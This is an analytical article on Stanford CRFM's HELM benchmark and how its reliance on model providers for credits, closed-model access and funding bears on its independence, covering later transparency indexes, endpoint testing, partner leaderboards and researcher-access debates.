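# Stanford HELM and the independence of AI benchmarks that rely on model providers for access

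## 2022: how HELM obtained access to closed models

Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM) is a benchmark that Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) published in November 2022. It compares language models by scoring their answers to a fixed set of test questions. CRFM ran it on 30 models from 12 organizations. Anyone could download 10 of the models. The other 20 ran on computers controlled by their makers, who gave CRFM free credits or private permission to use them.

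An evaluator who does not have a copy of a model has to test it remotely, usually through an API (application programming interface). The evaluator's program sends text over the internet to the provider, the company or group that makes the model and controls access to it. The provider's computers run the model on the text and send back the output. Providers of commercial APIs typically charge by the token, a piece of text about the size of a short word. They can also give away API credits, which are a prepaid allowance for such use.

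### CRFM's view of access before HELM

Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) announced the Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) in August 2021, with the computer scientist Percy Liang as director. Foundation models are large models, trained on broad data, that people then adapt to many uses; OpenAI's GPT-3 was the best-known example. Liang gave his reasons for starting the center in a June 2022 interview with his colleague Chris Potts on the CS224U Podcast (*Podcast episode*, 2022). He said that industry was driving the whole field and that people at Stanford wondered what a university could add. He did not expect to compete with OpenAI or Google at building models, but he thought CRFM was well placed to evaluate, document and criticize them.

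In May 2022, six months before HELM appeared, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues described how differently providers treated outside researchers in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms*. EleutherAI, Meta and the BigScience project released models openly. OpenAI offered the general public only an API, and Microsoft offered one only to selected academics. Google and DeepMind had published papers about their largest models but gave outsiders no access to the models.

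The four authors were troubled that each provider set its release policy alone. One careless release could harm everybody, and providers working separately would each have to rediscover the same dangers. The authors also saw release as a matter of degree. A provider could run a test on a researcher's behalf, which gives it the tightest oversight but makes its own staff a bottleneck. It could open an API while keeping the power to monitor use and revoke access. Or it could hand over the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, which permits research that an API does not.

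Their proposed remedy was a review board. A provider would post a call for proposals, listing the available models and the research it considered most urgent. A researcher would submit a two- or three-page proposal describing the aim, the kind of access needed and how they would handle ethical and security risks. At least three board members, including the provider, would review the proposal, and the board would recommend approving, rejecting or deferring it. The provider would make the final decision and, if it approved the proposal, release what the researcher had requested.

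Even in CRFM's ideal scheme, the provider made the final decision. The check on this power was that the wider community would know if a provider overruled the board. Liang and colleagues also warned that a board dominated by providers would be unlikely to win public trust, "and rightfully so."

In the June interview, Potts questioned Liang's description of CRFM as an independent institution with different incentives from a company's. Potts said that Stanford's students take jobs at the big technology companies, that those companies often fund its research, and that he worried about his own independence for that reason. Liang said the problem was on his mind. He compared CRFM's approach to that of security researchers, who tell a company privately about a software flaw, give it a chance to fix the problem, and go public if it will not. Potts then raised what he saw as the real test, in which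 a company gives CRFM access to a model in good faith, CRFM finds the model unsafe to deploy, and the company deploys it anyway. Liang replied that it would be interesting when that came up, and added that companies know far more than CRFM does about actual harms. "Our stance is independence," he said on the CS224U Podcast, but with "a certain amount of collaboration and constructiveness."

### What HELM was for

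The case for a common benchmark was strong. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) found that providers had been choosing their own tests for their models. The papers that introduced Google's T5 and Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model had no evaluation datasets in common. (Parameters are the numbers a model learns, and their count is the usual measure of its size.) As far as the team could tell, some commercial models had no public results.

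HELM put the same questions to every model, as far as possible. Its basic unit is the scenario, a use case such as answering questions about news articles. There are 16 core scenarios, and on each of them the team tried to measure seven things:

- accuracy
- calibration, or whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right
- robustness, for instance to typing errors
- fairness, for instance across dialects
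- bias
- toxicity
- efficiency

HELM covered 98 of the 112 combinations of scenario and metric. Another 26 scenarios tested particular skills and risks, such as reasoning or the reproduction of copyrighted text.

For a typical scenario, the HELM team wrote a prompt containing five worked examples and a new question, sent the same prompt to each model, and scored the output. Some scenarios also required the probabilities the model assigned to pieces of text, but none required access to its internal workings or training data. An API is therefore enough to run most of HELM. HELM raised the share of core scenarios on which the average model had results from 17.9% to 96.0%.

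If a benchmark covers only models that anyone can download, the public learns nothing from it about the commercial systems people actually use. Stanford HAI's *Improving Transparency in AI Language Models* (February 2023), a brief for policymakers, presented HELM as a way to inform the public about AI models, above all closed models and those already in wide use. HELM's list had grown to 34 models by then. Its public value came largely from models that CRFM could not run by itself.

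### Who gave what

In the HELM paper, Liang and colleagues sorted the original 30 models into three classes by access. Ten were open, meaning anyone could download the weights. Seventeen were limited-access, available through a commercial API. Three were closed, and the team could use them only because the provider made an exception for the project.

HELM launched on 17 November 2022 with a post by Bommasani, Liang and Lee, *Language Models are Changing AI*. They thanked AI21 Labs, Cohere and OpenAI for credits to run the limited-access models, and Anthropic and Microsoft for API access to the closed ones. The closed models were Anthropic-LM, with 52 billion parameters, and two sizes of TNLG v2, which Microsoft built with the chipmaker NVIDIA.

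Google also paid for part of HELM through a collaboration with Stanford HAI, and Schmidt Futures, a philanthropy, supported it through a grant program. Although Google helped fund the benchmark, CRFM could not get access to PaLM, a stronger model than the two open Google models it tested. A computing company that Liang co-founded, Together, supplied the infrastructure for the open models, drawing on machines at Stanford, ETH Zurich and elsewhere. This help mattered because the open models took about 19,500 hours of processor time, but anyone with enough hardware could have run them without asking their makers.

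Liang and colleagues wrote that, to get the access and resources it needed, "CRFM leverages its relationships with the associated foundation model developers." None of the access came through a review board of the kind CRFM had proposed in May. The paper's list of contributions credits Liang with working with partners to obtain the models. For TNLG v2, two co-authors listed under "Microsoft Turing" handled the access. Vishrav Chaudhary led the process, and Christian Cosgrove built and managed the API support. Microsoft did have an academic program with a public call for proposals, which the May post had cited as an example to follow, and Liang and colleagues thank that program by name in the HELM paper.

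Five people who commented on the May post also appear in the HELM paper's thanks for access, support or credits: Miles Brundage of OpenAI, Jack Clark and Deep Ganguli of Anthropic, Ellie Evans of Cohere and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. Brundage, Ganguli and Horvitz also gave feedback on the HELM manuscript, as did Opher Lieber of AI21 Labs. Researchers routinely thank such readers, and these thanks are not evidence that anyone altered a result. But the overlap suggests a small circle of contacts, and a less well-connected university might have found it harder to get access.

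### What the access was worth

Liang and colleagues published the number of tokens each model processed and, for the limited-access models, a cost at the providers' current prices. Since the providers had supplied credits, these prices are best read as the approximate retail value of a gift. Grouped by provider, the rows come to this:

| Provider | Models | Class | Tokens (millions) | Cost at listed prices |
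|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 10 | Limited-access | 3,504 | $21,231 |
| Cohere | 4 | Limited-access | 1,593 | $6,972 |
| AI21 Labs | 3 | Limited-access | 997 | $15,027 |
| Microsoft/NVIDIA | 2 | Closed | 835 | None listed |
| Anthropic | 1 | Closed | 768 | None listed |
| Makers of the open models | 10 | Open | 4,473 | 19,500 GPU hours |

The twenty models that CRFM tested through donated access account for about 7.70 billion of the 12.17 billion tokens, or 63%. OpenAI's models alone make up 29% of the tokens and almost half of the listed dollar cost.

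Liang and colleagues give a total of $38,001 for the commercial APIs, but the individual rows add up to $43,230. The $5,229 difference is exactly three times $1,743, the cost listed for each of Cohere's four models, so the totals match if that figure is counted only once. Perhaps $1,743 was the bill for all four models together and the table repeats it. Or perhaps each model did cost $1,743 and the stated total is too low. The four models answered exactly the same number of queries, which could explain identical costs. Either total is modest for a project with some 50 authors.

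The closed models have no listed price because Anthropic and Microsoft covered the cost themselves. Together, the models processed 1.60 billion tokens. At about $20 per million tokens, the price of OpenAI's davinci, the largest of the original GPT-3 models, that would have cost some $32,000. This estimate is probably high, because the smaller TNLG model has 6.7 billion parameters, the same as OpenAI's curie, which cost a tenth as much as davinci. Pricing the smaller TNLG model like curie lowers the estimate to about $24,500. Both estimates are only illustrations, and neither is a price that Anthropic or Microsoft quoted.

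The dollar values also don't show a difference between the two kinds of gift, credits and permission to use closed models. In principle, CRFM could have paid for the seventeen limited-access models like any other customer, and the runs it reported would have cost at most $43,230. Money was still a real constraint, and the team dropped its plan to test OpenAI's models more fully because of the cost. But CRFM could not have bought access to the three closed models, which it could include in HELM only with Anthropic's and Microsoft's consent.

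### The top of the ranking

CRFM had tested the three most accurate models through donated access. To rank models by accuracy, Liang and colleagues compared them in pairs on each core scenario and counted how often each one won. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 won more than 90% of its comparisons. The larger version of TNLG v2, with 530 billion parameters, came second, and Anthropic-LM, less than a tenth of that size, came third.

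Two of HELM's main findings depend on these models. The first is that instruction tuning (further training a model with human feedback so that it follows instructions) brings broad gains. The evidence was the strong performance of text-davinci-002 and Anthropic-LM, the only instruction-tuned models in the study apart from some much smaller ones from OpenAI. The second, which Bommasani and colleagues put near the top of their launch post, is that open models performed worse than the rest.

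On most core scenarios, the best open model trailed the best non-open one by about five points or less. The gap was wider on tests that rely on factual knowledge and on the two scenarios that asked models to rank passages for a search query. On TruthfulQA, which tests models on common misconceptions, text-davinci-002 scored 62.0% and the runner-up, Anthropic-LM, scored 36.2%. In six of the nine question-answering scenarios, no open model made the top three.

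Without the twenty donated models, this finding would disappear, since there would be nothing to compare the open models with. If only the three closed models were removed, it would still hold, because text-davinci-002 would still lead. Testing text-davinci-002 cost $9,337 at list price, so CRFM could have shown that open models lagged behind the best commercial API for less than $10,000 of its own money. But it could not have paid to find out that models unavailable to the public ranked second and third.

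## 2022 to 2023: what the dependence could change, and HELM's safeguards

Anthropic and Microsoft had more leverage over their part of HELM than OpenAI had over its part, even though OpenAI's gift covered more than twice as many tokens as theirs combined. CRFM could have paid for the credits OpenAI donated, but it could not have bought permission to use Anthropic's and Microsoft's closed models.

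The difference isn't absolute, because a company that sells access can also close a customer's account. CRFM planned to keep adding new models to HELM, so it had reason to stay on good terms with every provider. A company that gives Stanford free credits can also tell which account is running the benchmark, while a researcher with an ordinary paid account is more likely to get what ordinary customers get.

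In principle, a provider could use its control over access to keep a model out of the benchmark, limit how much it is tested, serve a special version for testing, influence how technical faults are handled, or press for changes before publication. These possibilities are inferred from how HELM worked and are not findings that any provider did these things.

### Models that CRFM could not get

Google was funding part of the project, but the choice of models doesn't suggest that this won it any favor. Liang and colleagues could not get access to Google's PaLM and LaMDA, or to Gopher, Chinchilla and RETRO from DeepMind, Google's sister company. Sebastian Gehrmann, Jason Wei and Yi Tay, who helped write the paper that introduced PaLM, did give CRFM feedback on HELM. The only Google models included were T5 and UL2, two smaller open models, and Google's researchers had not designed T5 to learn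 from examples in a prompt, as most of HELM required.

CRFM could not access PaLM or Gopher, which Liang and colleagues expected to be quite accurate, so OpenAI ranked first only among the models that CRFM could reach. Including those two models might also have widened the gap between open and non-open models.

A provider could also keep a weak model out of a benchmark to avoid a bad score. If many did so, the closed models left in the benchmark would be better than closed models in general. This doesn't seem to have happened with HELM, since CRFM expected at least two of the missing models to do well, but a benchmark that needs providers' permission can't prevent it.

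As a safeguard, CRFM named the missing models in the paper and called for common standards on research access. Liang and colleagues also recommended "developer-mediated access", in which the developer keeps control over how outsiders use the model. This might fill the gaps, but it would also increase dependence on providers, especially if the provider runs the tests itself.

### How much testing the credits allowed

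Limited credits most clearly affected HELM's copyright test. The team gave each model the opening of a passage and measured how much of the real continuation it reproduced. The passages came from 1,000 randomly chosen books, 20 bestsellers and the source code of the Linux operating system. Ideally, the team would have sampled many completions of each prompt to see the worst a model might do, but it sampled only one. Liang and colleagues attribute this to "token credit constraints", although elsewhere in the paper they describe the donated credits as sufficient.

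They warned that the test might be too small to detect copying reliably. If a model has a 5% chance of reproducing a certain passage each time someone prompts it, a single attempt will miss the copying 95% of the time. Fifty attempts would catch it at least once about 92% of the time (1 − 0.95^50).

Sampling only one completion per prompt therefore makes copying look rarer than it is, which helps the models that copy most. In HELM, those were models from OpenAI and Anthropic. There is no sign that either company wanted a smaller test, and CRFM could have afforded a larger one for the bestsellers. Generating 50 completions for each of the 20 bestseller prompts, at a generous 1,000 tokens each, would have taken a million tokens and cost about $20 per model at the price of OpenAI's davinci.

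Cost also restricted the rest of HELM. The team ran each scenario three times, each with a different random choice of worked examples, and used at most 1,000 test questions. Liang and colleagues acknowledged that some of their claims might not be statistically significant as a result. They also had people rate disinformation written by models, but limited time and money restricted this to six models. Microsoft's largest model was not one of them, because the team had to choose before all its results were in.

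Independence depends on who decided what to cut. CRFM gave every scenario a priority from 1 to 4, ran all the models on the top two levels, and published the list with its reasons. The priorities are debatable, but the paper presents them as the team's own, and CRFM applied them to open and donated models alike.

### What the provider served

An evaluator who uses an API tests an endpoint, the served copy of a model that answers the evaluator's queries. Providers could at any time change the endpoints that HELM used for commercial and closed models. Liang and colleagues published the times of their queries and reported version dates where they had them, as with Cohere's models. They otherwise assumed that the models did not change during the evaluation, and they expected any change to be gradual.

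A provider might also serve the evaluator a better version of a model than its customers get. This is only a possibility for HELM, but it became a public issue in 2025, when Meta entered a special version of Llama 4 in the Chatbot Arena ranking.

CRFM could have checked the limited-access models by repeating some of its queries from an ordinary paid account. Repeating 1% of its queries to text-davinci-002, about 6,000 queries, would have cost roughly $93. A large difference in the answers would have been a warning, though an ordinary update could also have caused it. Liang and colleagues do not mention such a check in their discussion of live systems. Statistical tests for comparing endpoints came later.

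Outsiders couldn't have made this comparison for the closed models, since there was no public version to compare them with. The three closed models account for about 2.0 million of HELM's 17.4 million queries, or 12%. Readers can inspect the recorded answers to those queries, but they can't send the queries again without the provider's consent. Queries to some limited-access models were also likely to become impossible to repeat, since Liang and colleagues expected that providers might eventually retire models tested in HELM.

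HELM's speed measurements raised a related problem, because a model's response time depends on the provider's computers and how busy they are. CRFM estimated how fast each model would run on the provider's hardware without delays from other traffic. It also estimated speed on standard hardware and software, which took the provider's equipment out of the comparison, but it could do this only when the provider had published the model's design.

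### Faults in a provider's system

AI21 Labs' API had two faults. An error in splitting text into tokens on its two larger models stopped Liang and colleagues from reporting results for one question-answering scenario. They corresponded with the company and expected a fix soon. All three AI21 models also returned wrong probabilities for some of their output, so the team left out the models' results for calibration and for the two scenarios on ranking search passages. The paper explains this omission but mentions no correspondence with AI21 about the probabilities.

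CRFM followed good practice by leaving out bad data and saying so, and it treated open models the same way. Five of them, including Google's two, produced no usable probabilities and also have gaps in their results. But a gap can help or hurt a model. Because HELM ranked models by their share of wins, a model's average improves when a scenario it would have done badly on is left out. It is unknown how the AI21 models would have done on the missing scenarios.

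It is normal for an evaluator to write to a company about a fault in its API. But the evaluator has to decide whether a poor result comes from a fault that should be repaired or reflects the model's performance. A provider in regular contact with the evaluator has more chances to argue for a repair. The AI21 case was easy to judge because the probabilities were plainly wrong.

### Facts and comments from providers

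CRFM could not always confirm basic details of the models it had access to. It asked OpenAI how the company had trained its newer models, how large they were and when they were released, but received no formal confirmation. This matters for HELM's finding about instruction tuning because the details of text-davinci-002's tuning were not public, as Bommasani and colleagues noted in their launch post. CRFM relied on its Microsoft co-authors for the sizes of Microsoft's models.

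CRFM also relied on providers to disclose contamination, meaning that a model had seen the test material, or very similar material, during training. Liang and colleagues listed every case they knew of. Anthropic's and Microsoft's models are on the list because those companies had said they trained them on The Pile, a public text collection that HELM also used as a test. AI21 Labs and Cohere had not disclosed their training data, and none of their models is on the list. A model with little recorded contamination may therefore be clean, or its provider may not have disclosed what it was trained on, so the list can make secretive providers look better than open ones.

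Readers at four of the five donors also had a chance to influence the paper before publication. But people who had worked on open models from Meta, EleutherAI, BigScience and Tsinghua University commented on the manuscript too, so this opportunity wasn't limited to donors.

Such readers can catch mistakes, but they can also ask for softer wording. The acknowledgements don't describe what changed in response to their comments. Neither the acknowledgements nor the paper's section on models gives the terms of access, such as whether a provider could see its results early or had any say over their publication. Without those terms, a reader of the paper can't verify that the donors had no veto.

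### CRFM's safeguards

CRFM protected against favoritism mainly by using uniform prompts. Small changes in a prompt can greatly change a model's score, so adjusting prompts to suit a donor's model would have been an easy way to help the donor. Meta's OPT, an open model with 175 billion parameters, scored 79.1% on a test of common sense when the team presented each possible answer separately, but only 30.2%, close to guessing, when the answers were listed together as in a multiple-choice exam.

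CRFM also published its code and all the raw prompts and completions. Outsiders can use them to recalculate a score, look for answers the team marked wrongly or try a different metric. This is strong protection against errors or bias in the scoring, but it can't reveal tests that the team decided not to run or the use of a special endpoint, whose output would look just as authentic.

The third safeguard was disclosure. In the paper, Liang and colleagues thanked 20 people at the five donor companies by name, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Cohere's, Aidan Gomez. Under the heading "Reflexivity", they discussed CRFM's relationships with developers and added that influential benchmarks often come from privileged, well-funded institutions such as Stanford, which lets a small part of the AI community set the direction for the rest. They encouraged people elsewhere to build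 benchmarks and invited anyone to add scenarios, metrics and models to HELM.

The Reflexivity statement was unusually frank about Stanford's advantages, but it addresses who gets to build benchmarks and doesn't discuss whether a developer's goodwill might affect the results. Readers who know who the donors were can raise that question, but they can't tell from that whether the results were affected.

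### Results that were bad for the donors

CRFM published some findings that were unlikely to please its donors. Liang and colleagues reported that OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and davinci and Anthropic's model reproduced more copyrighted text word for word than the other models tested. Most models copied nothing in the test, but davinci and Anthropic's model reproduced parts of the first few pages of several Harry Potter books. Anthropic's model and Meta's OPT reproduced long passages of the Dr. Seuss book *Oh, the Places You'll Go!* OpenAI's code models sometimes copied source code together with the programmers' comments.

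Donors' models also did badly on BBQ, a multiple-choice test of bias about social groups. In its ambiguous questions, the text doesn't give enough information to answer, and the right choice is to say so. A biased model tends to pick the person who fits a stereotype. Only three of HELM's models showed bias toward common social prejudices on these questions: text-davinci-002, Microsoft's largest model and the open model T0++. The bias was strongest in text-davinci-002.

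The BBQ result is less damning than it sounds, though. The same three models were the most accurate on the test as a whole, with text-davinci-002 at 89.5%, while none of the others scored above 40%. Guessing among three choices would give about 33%. A model that is barely answering the questions can get a low bias score without being fair. Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) describes how the company's staff later misread low scores from their own models. Some of the models had a bias score of zero, which seemed like progress until a check suggested by a colleague who had helped to create BBQ showed that they were not answering the questions at all.

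CRFM listed the copying and bias results among its main findings when it could have played them down, which is evidence against favoritism but doesn't rule it out. The models that copied most were also among the most accurate, so OpenAI and Anthropic received both criticism and praise in the same paper, and a company might well accept that mix. Published results also can't show whether the team avoided a harsher test because it wanted to keep its access, and the people involved may not notice such caution themselves.

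### Anthropic's complaint about the prompts

In October 2023 Anthropic, one of the donors, publicly criticized HELM while still giving CRFM access through its API. Anthropic saw advantages in the arrangement, which took little engineering work on its side and left the choice of tests to experts. But it had trained its Claude models to expect a conversation laid out as turns between a human and an assistant, and HELM's prompts did not use this layout because CRFM kept them consistent across models. As a result, Claude sometimes gave uncharacteristic answers, and Anthropic concluded that HELM gave "a misleading impression of Claude's performance."

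The complaint is plausible. Anthropic reported that trivial changes, such as replacing the round brackets around answer letters with square ones, could move a score on the popular MMLU test by about 5%. HELM's result for OPT shows a far larger effect from a bigger change in format. Liang and colleagues had already warned in the 2022 paper that a common format might suit some models badly, and they advised developers to state how their models should be evaluated, as Anthropic had now done for Claude.

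It is also the kind of complaint one would expect from a company unhappy with its scores. Anthropic didn't publish Claude's HELM results with and without its preferred layout, so readers couldn't tell from the post how much difference the layout made. An earlier Anthropic model had come third in HELM's accuracy ranking with the uniform prompts, although that doesn't show that those prompts suited Claude.

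The disagreement is a good sign for CRFM's independence, because CRFM kept its rule even though a donor thought HELM was treating its model unfairly. It is less reassuring about the accuracy of HELM's measurements. People who use Claude as Anthropic recommends would put their questions in the expected layout, so a score obtained without that layout may be a poor guide to the results they will get.

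CRFM could have kept its independence and dealt with the complaint by running Claude with and without Anthropic's advice and publishing both scores. It would have had to offer other providers the same option to avoid favoring Anthropic. This would have cost more, but readers could have seen how much of a model's score depended on advice from its maker.

Anthropic also complained that HELM was slow and could take months to evaluate a new model. It blamed this partly on HELM's reliance on volunteer engineers at a university and partly on the difficulty of coordinating two busy organizations. Money can solve only part of that problem. A well-funded evaluator can start testing a model on release day if the model has a public API, but has to wait for the provider if the model is closed. Until the evaluator finishes, the provider's own results may be the only ones available to the public.

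## 2023 to 2026: CRFM's later disclosures, partner-backed leaderboards and the end of new evaluations

On 12 June 2023, four months before Anthropic complained about HELM's reliance on volunteers, CRFM asked the US government to invest in public testing of AI models. Bommasani, Liang, a Stanford colleague and two Princeton researchers made the request in a letter to a Commerce Department agency that was collecting advice on AI accountability. Stanford CRFM's *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023) cited HELM as an example of a useful public evaluation and noted that Congress had already told the National Institute of Standards and Technology to build facilities for testing AI.

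Public money could have replaced HELM's donated credits, but HELM would still have needed providers' permission to use closed models. For access to closed models, the signatories wanted the government to require every developer to set up a program for outside researchers, and they cited Microsoft's academic program. They expected some companies to resist. One fallback they suggested was developer-mediated access, which the HELM paper had also recommended, but this would have let providers keep their veto.

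The signatories described academia's strength as "neutral science divorced from commercial interests." The phrase reasonably describes what public funding might make possible, but it overstates HELM's independence. Google had helped fund HELM, and five model providers had given it credits or access. The signatories did not mention that support in their letter.

In May 2026, a page on Stanford CRFM's website still acknowledged API credits from AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha, Anthropic, Cohere, OpenAI and Microsoft. All but Aleph Alpha, a German company, had been HELM donors in 2022. The page also listed Microsoft, Google and Together as donors of computing power, and Google as a general supporter of CRFM. It gave no amounts or dates and did not connect any gift to a project, so readers could not tell whether a company was still donating in 2026 or which HELM results its credits had paid for.

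### Personal and institutional ties

In another project, which scores AI developers on how much they reveal about their models, CRFM's researchers disclosed their own links to companies. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2023) rated ten developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company states the size of its model. The average score was 37 and the highest was 54. Because the scores could affect particular companies, the team listed each author's connections to the industry and took a broad view of what might count as a conflict of interest.

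Liang was a postdoctoral researcher at Google in 2011 and 2012. He consulted for Microsoft from May 2018 to May 2023, and CRFM tested the company's two closed models during that time. In July 2022, four months before HELM's launch, he co-founded Together AI, which supplied HELM's infrastructure.

The results give little support to the idea that these ties might have influenced HELM, which is an inference from the dates. Liang and colleagues included an embarrassing result for Microsoft among their main findings. On NarrativeQA, a test of questions about stories, the accuracy of Microsoft's larger model dropped from 72.6% to 38.9% when the team altered the text, for instance by adding typing errors. Together hosts open models and would presumably have liked them to do well, but HELM reported that they lagged.

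The HELM paper had disclosed CRFM's relationships with companies, but the index covered its own authors one by one and dated most of their ties, so readers can see the overlap with HELM.

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) again listed individual ties, including Liang's former consultancy for Microsoft, which was now one of the 14 developers scored. It did not include a statement about CRFM's own dealings with those companies. That was a gap, because a research center can depend on a company that none of its researchers has worked for.

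*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) partly filled this gap. It disclosed that CRFM and its parent institute, HAI, had relationships with many of the companies in the index, "including partnerships with Google and IBM," and said these relationships had not affected the method, data collection, scoring or results. The disclosure names no other partners and does not mention API credits.

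IBM came first that year with 95 points out of 100, the highest score in the index's history. This looks awkward, but the score is much easier to check than a HELM result from a closed model, because the team published the information behind each company's score. IBM disclosed enough to meet six indicators that no other company met. Ties to CRFM also didn't generally bring high scores. Google got 41, about the average, and OpenAI, which donated credits, fell from 49 in 2024 to 35.

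Wan and colleagues also disclosed that Kevin Klyman, one of the index's lead authors, had taken a job at Google in October 2025. They wrote that the scores were final by then, that he had no part in the project afterwards, and that Bommasani had independently reviewed his contributions. They did not say when he and Google began discussing the job, which would be more useful for judging a conflict because the team had been scoring companies since July.

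The index also depends on providers, though less than HELM did. Its team asked companies to submit reports on themselves, and 14 agreed in 2024 but only seven in 2025. Microsoft and Cohere, both donors to HELM, declined in 2025 and were not scored. The team still scored six other companies that submitted no report, because it needed only public information, whereas testing a closed model requires access from its provider. Wan and colleagues also found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests used on its models, so the contamination problem HELM had in 2022 remained.

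### Testing which model an API serves

In 2024 Liang helped develop a check for another of HELM's weaknesses, its assumption that an endpoint serves the model it is supposed to. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) named HELM as a benchmark that could be misled. They were mainly worried about companies that host models and alter them without telling customers. A host can save money by quantizing a model (storing its weights less precisely), which may make it less capable. A host can also train the model further or add a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-made.

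The tester needs a set of prompts and a reference copy of the model, such as weights downloaded from its developer. In the main simulations, the prompts were 25 snippets of Wikipedia text in five languages, which the models had to continue. The tester runs each prompt about ten times on the reference copy and ten times through the endpoint, with the same settings, and checks whether the two sets of answers vary in the same way. One run is not enough, because models choose words partly at random and identical copies often give different answers.

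To find out, the tester compares pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts how often they have the same token in the same position. This gives three averages: the similarity between two reference answers, between two endpoint answers, and between one of each. The test combines them into a distance:

distance = similarity within the reference + similarity within the endpoint − 2 × similarity between them

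Suppose two reference answers match in 60% of positions on average, and so do two endpoint answers. If pairs with one answer from each set also match in 60% of positions, the distance is 0.6 + 0.6 − 1.2 = 0, and there is no sign of a difference. If those mixed pairs match in only 50%, the distance is 0.2. Some distance will arise by chance, so the tester can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recalculate the distance each time. If the original distance is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the tester concludes that the endpoint is serving something different.

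In simulations with quantized and watermarked models, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4%. It was much less likely to detect a model stored at 16-bit precision, the mildest of the changes. It also detected further training more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 examples.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tried the test on 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's open Llama models, at a cost of less than $1 each. Eleven failed, meaning that their output differed from that of Meta's released weights. At the 5% false-alarm rate used in the simulations, one would expect only one or two of 31 faithful endpoints to fail by chance. Some of the eleven were further from Meta's weights than an entirely different model would have been. Failing doesn't show that an endpoint is worse, but a benchmark that uses one of these endpoints is reporting results for something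 other than the original model under that model's name.

For a closed model, the evaluator has no reference copy. Gao and colleagues suggest using an earlier sample from the same API as the reference, which can show whether the model has changed over time. But if a provider gave the evaluator a special version from the start, both samples would come from that version and the test would find no difference. With a commercial API, the evaluator could instead test a sample obtained with its donated credits against one from an ordinary paid account, although Gao and colleagues don't propose this. HELM's three closed models had no public version to supply the second sample.

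### Leaderboards made with companies

By 2025 CRFM was also producing HELM leaderboards with companies. In September it published HELM Long Context, which ranks models on how well they handle very long documents (Stanford CRFM, 2025). CRFM collaborated on it with the luxury-goods group LVMH, and HAI's corporate affiliates program funded it. The announcement says CRFM tested ten models, but its results list eleven, from Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Writer.

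The project was justified because providers had published their own scores using different versions of the tests. Google had used an internal version that outsiders could not obtain, and Meta had not specified which version of one test it used. CRFM gave every model the same five tasks, with 100 questions each. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had the best average, 0.588 out of 1. One task was OpenAI's own version of a retrieval test, but Writer's Palmyra X5 scored highest on it.

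LVMH had no model in the ranking. A company that buys AI services may prefer some suppliers or want tests that resemble its own work, but it gains nothing obvious when one provider ranks first.

In December 2025, CRFM published *HELM Arabic*, a leaderboard produced with Arabic.AI, a company that makes language models. Arabic.AI's LLM-X had the highest average score and came first on six of the seven tests. Yifan Mai, who co-wrote the original HELM paper, wrote the announcement with Taleb and Elhagry. It gives no affiliations for the three, so readers can't tell from it whether any of them worked for Arabic.AI. It also doesn't explain what the company contributed or who paid for the work.

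Arabic.AI's LLM-X may simply be very good at Arabic. The leaderboard used established tests made by other researchers, and HELM usually releases every request and response, so outsiders can check the scoring. But a company that helps to prepare a leaderboard may know in advance which tests will be on it, and outsiders can't tell from the released responses whether it trained or selected its model with those tests in mind. The announcement does not suggest that Arabic.AI did so.

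Many recent models have a thinking mode, in which they write out their reasoning before they answer. Mai and colleagues switched it off where they could and excluded any model that could not run without it. This made the comparison more uniform but also removed possible rivals to LLM-X. The researchers gave reasons for their other main choices, such as using Arabic letters for the answer options, but none for this one. LLM-X's first place therefore applies only to the models they tested without thinking and does not establish that it is the best model at Arabic.

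Six months later, CRFM corrected a bug that had left out passages needed to answer some questions in two of the tests, ArabicMMLU and MadinahQA. In an erratum dated 3 June 2026, Mai and colleagues reported that the corrected version made "slight changes to some scores", but they did not say whether the ranking had changed. LLM-X had won every test except ArabicMMLU, so the bug could have affected only one of its six first places, the one on MadinahQA. Its lead in the overall average is less certain because that average included both tests.

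CRFM could have avoided most of these doubts by stating Arabic.AI's role and funding in the announcement, as it had stated who paid for HELM Long Context. It could also have shown separate results for models with thinking switched on. Neither announcement describes a check that the endpoints served the same models that customers received, even though Liang and his co-authors had published a cheap way to test this a year earlier.

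### Maintenance mode

HELM stopped adding evaluations to its leaderboards on 1 June 2026, under its *Maintenance Mode Policy* (2026). CRFM had intended HELM to be a "living benchmark", with new models and tests added continuously. The existing leaderboards and code remain available, and volunteers maintain them when they have time. The maintainers gave no reason for the change, though they wrote that they no longer had the capacity to support research collaborations.

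Outsiders can still run their own evaluations with the software, and the volunteers accept code for widely used models and tests. They also let people develop separate versions of HELM that don't claim Stanford's endorsement. But the results won't go onto the official leaderboards, so models released since June 2026 will be missing even if their providers are willing to give access.

HELM's maintainers warned that parts of the software may stop working as providers change their APIs or retire models, and advised users to test it before relying on it. CRFM had described HELM Long Context and HELM Arabic as reproducible with this software. Reproducing the results for closed models on those leaderboards now depends on the providers keeping the models available and on a volunteer updating the code when an API changes.

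## 2024 to 2026: the wider dispute over researcher access and evaluator independence

CRFM tested HELM's closed models with their providers' help. Researchers without such help can buy an ordinary account, but using it to look for a model's failings may break the provider's rules. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asked providers to promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test their systems in good faith. (Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses.) CRFM's Liang and Bommasani were among the paper's 23 authors, who also circulated the proposal as an open letter.

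### Terms of service and the safe-harbor proposal

Providers' terms commonly forbid users to bypass a model's safeguards or make it produce material such as hate speech. These rules are aimed at malicious users, but researchers must also try to bypass a safeguard to test whether it works. The provider can then close the researcher's account without explanation, or even sue. Researchers often need the same account for other work. Because of these risks, some choose milder tests or share their findings only with close contacts.

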